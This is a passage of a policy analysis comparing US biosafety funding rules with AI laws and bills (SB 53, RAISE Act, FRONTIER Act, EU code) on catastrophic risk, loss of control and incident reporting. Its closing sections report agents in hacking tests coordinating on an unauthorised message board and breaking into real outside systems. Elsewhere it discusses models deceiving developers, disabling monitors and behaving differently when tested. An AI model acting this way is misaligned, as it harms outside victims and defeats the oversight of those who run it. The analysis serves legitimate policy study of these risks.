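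For work abroad, the policy is broader than the order in one respect. The order ended funding for DGOF research in countries of concern, and for other life-science research there that could reasonably pose a threat. The policy bars federal funding for any life-science research in those countries, even a harmless study of soil bacteria in China. In other countries with inadequate oversight, only research that could reasonably pose a threat needs a special assessment.

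### Disagreement about the new policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy was too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warned that shutting down the categories of research the policy defines would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, saw the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet US standards. Within the United States, he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research.

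Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, made a different criticism. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the same text, an agency that reads "substantial risk" as near certainty, and accepts every "no", could fund work that Lipsitch has spent years opposing. An agency that treats every resistant microbe as a threat to society could stop the invented tuberculosis study. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University and one of the critics of list-based rules in Warmbrod and colleagues' paper, told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to discourage research into infectious diseases.

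Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*. As quoted by Nextgov, he argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, that all biomedical research must monitor risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. In an NIH statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also stressed that the policy was the first explicit government-wide ban.

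Many of the policy's critics would accept at least the first of these principles. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter control of experiments that could cause a pandemic. But the 2025 suspensions suggest that officials may struggle to identify those experiments from this definition. NIH's leaders and its specialists produced different lists from the same wording, and the leaders resolved the disagreement by pausing everything on the longer list. The new definition of consequences and a single board for all agencies may help, but the board can ensure consistency only for projects that reach it.

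### What is in force in December 2026

CIDRAP reported that the government would implement the policy in mid-November 2026. That date probably comes from one of several deadlines in the text, all of which run from 20 July:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies establish the independent review board |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions, and officials draw up the list of foreign entities of concern |
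| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Agencies issue their own implementation guidance and add the new terms to grants, and institutions set up committees and appoint contact officers |

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives scientists only the earlier deadline for the guidance, which agencies have 120 days to publish. Even if every agency had met that deadline, universities would have had another two months to set up the committees that prepare cases for the board.

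The suspension under the 2025 order lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms both exist, so a delay to either keeps the flagged projects on hold. In late November, a week after the 120-day deadline, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and described the flagged research as paused until NIH set its own requirements. The page included NIH notices from 13 and 16 November, so someone was keeping it up to date, but it listed no NIH guidance on DGOF research.

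At the start of December 2026, the ban on federal funding for DGOF research is official policy, but the system for deciding what counts as DGOF does not appear to be fully working. The policy has formally replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules. Privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money remains outside the ban, and according to the policy, stopping it would take a new law. Projects that NIH flagged in the summer of 2025 have been on hold for about 17 months, and some of the guidance they are waiting for isn't due until 16 January 2027 under the policy's timetable.

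## What AI laws and bills count as catastrophic risk

Unlike the 2026 biology policy, California's AI law, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law, in force since January 2026, covers harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. New York later adopted the same definition, and members of the US House have put modified versions of it into two federal proposals.

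### California's wording, clause by clause

The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to harm above either threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

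- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "foreseeable and material" set the bar for probability, and they are about as vague as "non-trivial likelihood" in the biology policy.

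The definition covers almost everything a company does with a model, including development, storage and internal use. A model that the company never releases can therefore pose a catastrophic risk while employees use it to write code, or while its files are stored on a server that someone might break into. The model also doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. The case still counts if the model solves one production problem for a group that then kills 60 people with nerve gas.

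Deaths and serious injuries count together, and the total must be more than 50. A gas release that seriously injures 51 people is therefore large enough, even if they all survive. Chin gave a far larger example of a catastrophe, with several million deaths.

The phrase "single incident" is harder to apply. If a model acting on its own defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each over a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the separate frauds were one incident. Two attacks that each killed 30 people would raise the same problem.

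The weapons clause covers a short list of weapons, so companies know which ones to test for. But it doesn't cover a model that helps someone build a truck bomb, however many people the bomb kills. The clause also covers only "expert-level" help, a term the statute doesn't define.

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and other crimes applies only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model, which leaves a less obvious gap. A criminal gang might use a model to write malicious software, checking every step, and then do $2 billion of damage to hospitals and factories with it. None of the three clauses would cover this, because the attack involves no CBRN weapon, the gang supervises the model throughout, and the model follows instructions. The clause on crimes would apply if the gang instead gave the model a list of targets and left it unsupervised. "Meaningful" more naturally describes how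 much control people have than whether they mean well, though a lawyer could argue that supervision by criminals never qualifies. SB 53 therefore seems to leave out one of the most ordinary forms of misuse, even though it covers a model that escapes all human control.

Accidents may also fall outside the definition. If a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and 60 people die, the model has not evaded anyone's control, and a human operator who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder. Even when a model's conduct looks deliberate, the comparison with a human is awkward, because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and lawyers would have to work out the equivalent for a model.

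Only the clause about evading control directly addresses loss of control. It applies if the model evades the control of either its developer or its user, so it covers a model that obeys the company but not the customer. But "evading" suggests that the model acts to escape control. If a company gradually came to depend on a model that nobody could safely switch off, people might have lost control without the model having evaded anything.

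Finally, the definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone could get in a substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, as the other source. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model collects scattered facts from 40 public papers and explains them to a beginner, since only the individual facts were already public. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which the main definition already implies.

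### How the other texts differ

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York passed in June 2025 instead defined "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* summarises as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition did not list loss of control separately, though the second category would have covered a model that escaped and committed crimes.

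The governor signed that version in December 2025, but legislators replaced the whole text before it took effect. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, copies California's thresholds, routes and exclusions almost word for word. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its definition is also close to California's, but it drops the words "single incident". *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, notes this difference. Without those words, the definition could cover the 100,000 frauds taken together. It would also help with slow harms, such as a model that contributes to a few deaths a month until the total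 passes 50. However, a developer would have to add up harms that have little in common, possibly over several years.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, restores the single-incident limit. It also adds "cyber weapon" to the four CBRN types in the weapons clause. This closes most of the gap in California's law, because the clause applies regardless of human oversight and so could cover the gang that supervised its attack.

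Second, the sponsors replaced "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The new wording is easier to check in some ways, since an evaluator can search for the same information elsewhere. But it could leave out patient explanation of public papers, which may be the help a beginner most needs. Read literally, it even leaves out help from any chatbot the public can use. The sponsors can hardly have meant that. The bill's separate exclusion for public information specifies a source other than an AI model, and they could fix this by adding the same words to the weapons clause.

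The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths. By default, the Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing such risks. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act.

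The code then names four risks that every company that signs its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The EU therefore defines systemic risk by its outcomes and also sets a minimum list of risks to assess.

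The code's wording on loss of control is also broader than California's, because it depends on whether people can still direct or shut down the model, even if the model never tried to escape. It lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, which a company can study before any harm has happened. The American definitions also cover the risk in advance, but they tie it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so a developer has to connect an odd laboratory test result to a very large accident.

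| Text and its status in December 2026 | Harm threshold | Routes to harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53**, in force | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level CBRN help; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Named as a route |
| **RAISE Act as passed**, replaced before taking effect | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons; crime without human intervention | Not a separate route |
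| **RAISE Act as amended**, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Named as a route, and also in the duties on internal use |
| **Great American AI Act**, discussion draft | Close to SB 53, without the single-incident limit | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| **FRONTIER Act**, July version, before the House | Same as SB 53 | Non-public help with CBRN or cyber weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Named as a route, and reportable even if it does no harm |
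| **EU Code of Practice**, in use but voluntary | No number | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; others the developer identifies | One of four risks that signatories must assess |

Legislators also had to decide what counts as property. California and New York include intangible property, such as data, so their definitions can cover damage from cyberattacks. New York and the FRONTIER Act exclude falls in share prices. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing news story that cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1% would count as $10 billion of damage.

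### When a company must report an incident

All of these American texts also define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the government. The term sounds like a catastrophic risk that has come true, but that is only one of the four kinds of incident in California's definition. The others are:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds)
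- the developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The duty to report incidents is much wider than the definition of catastrophic risk in some ways and narrower in others. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, and may have to report a model's deception even if it hurt no one. But a developer can regard the theft of its model weights as a serious catastrophic risk, and have to plan for it, yet have no duty to report a theft if nobody has been hurt yet.

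The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement from the theft and loss-of-control clauses. This table applies the definitions to five invented cases. New York's amended definition gives the same results as California's.

| What happens | California | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report |
| A model escapes control and destroys $200 million of data, but hurts nobody | No report, unless it also deceived its developer as described above | Report |
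| A model escapes control and injures one person | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, showing a much greater catastrophic risk | Report | Report |
| A gang closely supervises a model's $2 billion cyberattack | Probably no report | Report, if the model's help was not publicly available |

For theft and loss of control, California counts physical harm to people, but it counts property damage only if the damage is large enough to be catastrophic. Many AI systems work entirely on computers, so one that escaped control might well do a great deal of damage before it injured anyone. A government that relied on this definition for early warning of loss of control would miss some of the most useful cases.

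One reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that neither state's definitions nor the FRONTIER Act's explain what loss of control means. It is unclear, for example, whether a company has lost control of an agent that keeps working for ten minutes after an employee tells it to stop. Under California's law, the answer hardly matters if nobody is hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cautious company might report hundreds of such events, and officials would have to find the serious ones among them. The bill lets officials require more information in each report, but a definition of loss of control would probably help more.

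According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft didn't require actual harm, but it left out deceptive models altogether. That would have been a strange omission, since a model tricking its developer into switching off a monitor may be the clearest available warning of a later loss of control. The sponsors put deception back in the FRONTIER Act.

California's law contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one for employees, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. It also covers all foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents count as "covered employees" under the law's whistleblower provisions. An engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only property damage would therefore qualify, although the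 company would not have to report such a theft to the state.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers have 15 days under California's law and the Great American AI Act draft, and 72 hours under New York's law. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident happened. All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which covers a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control.

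### What a developer must do about a covered risk

Much of the work that follows from these definitions goes into a document, the frontier AI framework. Under New York's amended Act, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write one, publish it and comply with it. The law defines the framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so it doesn't have to cover risks outside the definition. A company could leave out the closely supervised cyberattack, although many would probably include it anyway.

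The framework must explain how the company does several things:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- reduces the risks it finds, and reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside experts to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
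- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The last item requires companies to plan for loss of control, which the definition only names. Each company must explain how it would deal with a model that gets around supervision while employees are using it, possibly before its public release. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any such internal assessments, normally every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so companies can largely prepare one set of documents for both states.

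Neither state prescribes particular tests. Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides how to assess its models, and publishes a summary of the results when it releases a new model. It could meet this duty with a year of experiments on deception or with a few pages of general statements. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this may not prevent vague frameworks, since a vague statement can be true.

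Smaller developers of frontier models don't have to write a framework or publish risk assessments. They must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The amended Act drops this ban and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York therefore ended up with a lower casualty threshold and an explicit clause on loss of control, but weaker duties. This is nearly the reverse of US biology policy, where officials widened the definition and introduced a funding ban at the same time. Companies have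 less reason to oppose a broad definition if the usual result is more paperwork.

The federal proposals would add outside checks to deal with vague frameworks. Under the Great American AI Act draft, large developers would hire a licensed private organisation, called an independent verification organisation, to judge every six months whether they were managing catastrophic risk adequately. The Department of Commerce could also set minimum standards for the frameworks. Bullock thought this would be a significant improvement on the state laws, but pointed out that it wasn't clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

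The FRONTIER Act would divide companies into three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish model reports and report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also write a framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they were following it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would hire a verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough.

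To pass, a company would need "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several diseases could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than one that writes advertisements. The footnote on medical countermeasures in the 2026 biology policy has a similar effect. Both require someone to compare a speculative benefit with a speculative catastrophe. Developers will usually know more about the benefits than outsiders, and they have good reason to be optimistic about them.

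Bullock's complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act too, though with less force. A company that receives a critical report must explain in writing what it will do, and the verification organisation must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill punishes companies that don't reply or don't give access to their records, but it has no ordinary penalty for replying with an inadequate plan. The government's main remedy would be an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The suspension could last up to 45 days on preliminary grounds and up to 90 days after a full finding. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

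The definition matters most here because the order could stop a company's work, and this part is loosely worded. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". But a risk of harm can be present today even if the harm is years away. If there is now a foreseeable and material chance of a model escaping control, the Secretary could argue that the risk is present. A judge would probably give more weight to the word "imminent" and look for harm that was close, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by referring to harm instead of risk.

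The bill also limits how officials can change which models it covers. They must review the computing and revenue thresholds every two years and consider, among other things, whether developers can now train models more efficiently, but they may only raise the thresholds. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, officials could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

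The EU code requires more specific work. Signatories write a safety and security framework, evaluate their models for each of the four named risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also normally let independent outside experts evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. A company that signed the safety chapter could not satisfy it by studying only weapons, because it would also have to evaluate its model for loss of control. How carefully it did so would still depend partly on the company and on how closely the AI Office checked.

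### Congress is still changing the wording

None of the federal proposals has become law. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the June text as a way to collect feedback before a formal bill. Capitol Releases, which carries congressional press statements, describes the FRONTIER Act as an update of the draft's Commerce-related parts after seven weeks of feedback. Obernolte introduced the act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

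Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that within a month one of the draft's original supporters, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing to add language on keeping models contained. This followed a security incident that summer involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill already covered evading control, but Subramanyam wanted it to address containment directly.

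*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July definitions may therefore change before the House votes.

Senators are working on a separate bill. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published any text, so it was unclear whether loss of control would count as a catastrophic risk. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks,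 mentioned biological and nuclear threats when he described the work.

The definition Congress chooses could in practice replace the states' definitions. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California and New York laws, and a similar Illinois law, among those the bill targets. If Congress passed a bill like this but removed the clause on evading control, companies might no longer have to cover loss of control in the frameworks they write for California. States could argue that they can still regulate risks outside the federal definition, and the courts would have to decide.

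## What rules limited to misuse leave out

In 2024, four US senators proposed federal rules for advanced AI that covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. Meta's 2025 safety policy had much the same scope. Neither text is in force in December 2026, because the senators' bill expired and Meta has since added loss of control. The nearest current equivalent is a voluntary White House testing arrangement based on models' hacking skills, and most of its details are secret. Congress could still pass a definition limited to misuse, and a series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what it would leave out.

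### Two proposals in the Senate

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, published by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in April 2024, named four risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify a federal body before starting, build in safeguards against the four risks, and obtain a licence before release. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" those safeguards. A model that kept trying to switch off its own monitoring could therefore have received a licence, as long as it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon or hack a computer.

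The senators explained their aims in a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Romney wanted to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI without hampering American innovation. The senators didn't explain in the release why the framework left out loss of control. They may have seen AI as a familiar kind of national security problem. They wanted to staff the new body partly with federal experts in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security, and the government already employed many such experts.

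In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which also covered radiological risks. The bill would have let a new office in the Department of Commerce review a model for up to 90 days and then ban its release. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years.

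The bill also said the office "may not require" tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Officials would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, starting within three years, and report to Congress. If the head of the office had come to believe that loss of control was the greatest danger, he or she could have reported on it but could not have made a company test for it.

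*King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) again gave misuse by foreign adversaries as the reason for the bill, and promised a presumption that models would be approved. That Congress ended two weeks after the bill's introduction without passing it.

MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, welcomed the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment", where misalignment means that a model's aims differ from the ones its developer intended. But little in the bill's text suggests that it covers misalignment.

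Suppose two models are equally good at hacking. One hacks only when a user asks it to, while the other also hacks whenever a break-in would help it finish a task. The bill's evaluation would have measured what a model could do against what a person could do without one, so both models would have received the same score. The company could then have trained both to refuse requests for hacking, which would have addressed the hacking that users request but not the break-ins the second model attempts on its own. An official might have stretched the bill's wording to cover attacks that nobody requested, since they are still a cyber risk, but the bill did not require companies to look for them.

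The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks advanced AI may threaten human existence, had asked the senators for a wider scope that May. In its comments on the framework, MIRI (2024) called it an excellent first step, but recommended above all that companies test for risks from the model itself. Examples included a model that copies itself to another computer, attacks other systems to gain resources, or manipulates the people operating it. Since a model could do these things before its release, MIRI wanted tests during training too. The bill applied some of its testing standards to training, but only for weapons and cyber risks.

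MIRI admitted that the tests it wanted, for dangerous autonomy, were harder to design than tests for misuse. A company can test for misuse by asking a biologist which steps in making a weapon are the most dangerous, then checking whether the model helps with them. Testing for dangerous autonomy requires working out the full range of things the model can do, and scientists don't know how to tell when they have found them all. MIRI concluded that the subject needed more research, but a legislator could just as easily treat the difficulty as a reason not to require the tests by law.

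### Meta's change of mind

Meta explained its reasons more explicitly. Its first frontier framework (Meta, 2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which Meta called the most urgent catastrophic outcomes. Meta did not want to spread its efforts "across a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly present.

Meta's framework included a risk only if it met four tests. Meta had to be able to simulate a plausible path to the harm. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale, and it had to be one that nobody could cause with existing tools. Its effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

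None of these four tests rules out loss of control, and Meta kept them almost unchanged when it added that risk in April 2026. Its view of the technology changed instead. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), says the company now checks how more advanced models behave "when given greater autonomy". The announcement doesn't mention California's SB 53, which names loss of control and had taken effect three months earlier.

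Under its new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses the risk of losing control of a model by watching for failures in the safeguards that would probably have to fail first, rather than by measuring harm in deaths or dollars. Meta argues that many of the eventual harms are hard to foresee. It concentrates on its ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use. A model could undermine these safeguards by recognising tests and behaving differently during them, or by disabling its monitors.

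Meta tested its Muse Spark model for these risks and concluded that it wasn't capable enough of acting on its own to pose them.

The wider framework also uses less strict wording. Meta labelled its highest risk level "stop development" in 2025 and "develop with mitigations" in 2026. The rules differ less than the labels, because both versions let work continue once Meta has adequate safeguards.

### The White House's secret threshold

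On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). The order gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies would also decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such models before release, for a period that JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts at 30 days.

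The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", which helps explain why the arrangement is voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework by early August but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

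After a meeting with companies on 4 August, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the tests would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). It also confirmed that the hacking threshold was secret. Exempting open-weight models is odd for an arrangement about hacking because, as MIRI pointed out, anyone who has a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

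Under the published terms, a model that deceived its developer would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Officials might also test covered models for deception, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. It is also unclear how voluntary the tests are. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

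At the end of September, six companies also signed a White House pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Such controls could include supervision of a company's own AI agents, so describing the government's whole approach as limited to misuse would be a mistake.

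### Three groups of safety work

A misuse-only rule would still require a lot of work from a company. The table sorts common kinds of safety work by whether a rule like the senators' bill would call for them.

| Called for | Not called for | Useful against both misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how much a model helps people make weapons or hack | Testing what a model does when nobody has asked for harm | Protecting model weights |
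| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Supervising AI agents inside the company | Measuring how well a model can hack |
| Vetting users | Researching why models deceive people or break rules | Limiting which systems a model can reach |

The bill would have required companies to compare what people could do with a model's help and without it. For example, a company might give one group of beginners a model and another group only ordinary websites, then see how far each got with a harmless substitute for weapons work. Both Senate texts also included customer vetting. The framework would have allowed the release of some riskier models only to vetted customers or for limited public use, and the bill would have made sellers of advanced chips and computing services check the identity of foreign customers.

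The work in the middle column is missing partly because the bill defined "deploy" as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could have used 1,000 agents to write code for its next model without needing a review first, and nobody would have had to check whether the agents were following instructions.

Meta's two frameworks show what a company may add once it counts loss of control as a risk. In the 2026 version, Meta promises to assess the risks of using models internally and to report signs of scheming or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It also plans to publish a description of how its models should behave, which will include accepting shutdown, and to test whether they follow it. These are plans, so they don't show how much work Meta has done.

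Companies would do some of this without any rule, since an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product. They have less commercial reason to look for rare behaviour that customers may never notice, because a model that behaves well during tests and badly on one task in 100,000 could still sell very well.

Protecting weights is the clearest example of work that helps with both dangers. MIRI expected that security against thieves would also make it harder, at least at first, for a model to copy its own weights to another computer. But a thief usually has to break into the company's network, while an AI agent may already be inside it with a password. MIRI therefore wanted extra protection designed to stop models, and wanted companies to start early because it could be expensive and slow to build.

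Limiting what a model can reach also has two uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. It focuses on permissions and surroundings because researchers still know little about which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. A company can disconnect a test computer from the internet without knowing anything about the model's aims, and doing so also stops malicious software made during the test from spreading.

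### Break-ins that no user wanted

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, many of them attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

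Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems, also during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

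OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not part of their task, while Anthropic's models did roughly what the test asked, but to real victims. No user in either case wanted to harm anyone.

All these break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, the tests that a misuse-only rule calls for. Companies would run them anyway, so such a rule would not have caused the incidents. But a government that required more hacking tests without better supervision of the agents being tested could increase the danger it was trying to reduce. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed its framework only weeks after rogue agents breached companies. Officials had chosen hacking skill as the trigger in June, before the break-ins.

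None of these events counts under a trigger that covers only harm a person causes on purpose. The senators' bill was a little wider, because it referred to cyber risks without always specifying an attacker. When the company applied to release the model, an official could have cited the break-ins as evidence that it was good at hacking. The bill would have required developers to submit their test results, but not to report incidents.

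Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the break-ins if the models involved fell below the 10^26 threshold. A capable model could easily fall below it, because the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to an estimate cited by MIRI. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years.

If the models did qualify, their behaviour fits one of California's routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents arguably evaded control as well. But the harm was far too small to meet the definition. There is no sign that the break-ins killed or injured anyone, or did anything close to $1 billion of damage.

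That also removes most of the reasons for a report under SB 53, since its clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury. The remaining ground for a report is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents might qualify because of their message board, but a lawyer would have to show that they used deception and that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking. Anthropic probably didn't have to report its incidents, because its models hid nothing.

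The version of the FRONTIER Act pending in the U.S. House of Representatives drops the injury condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. It's less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report its incidents, because the bill doesn't define loss of control and Anthropic could presumably have stopped its models once it noticed what they were doing.

Other definitions would lead to different answers. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that treats a system as out of control if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," which would probably include all the break-ins. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, so it would probably exclude them.

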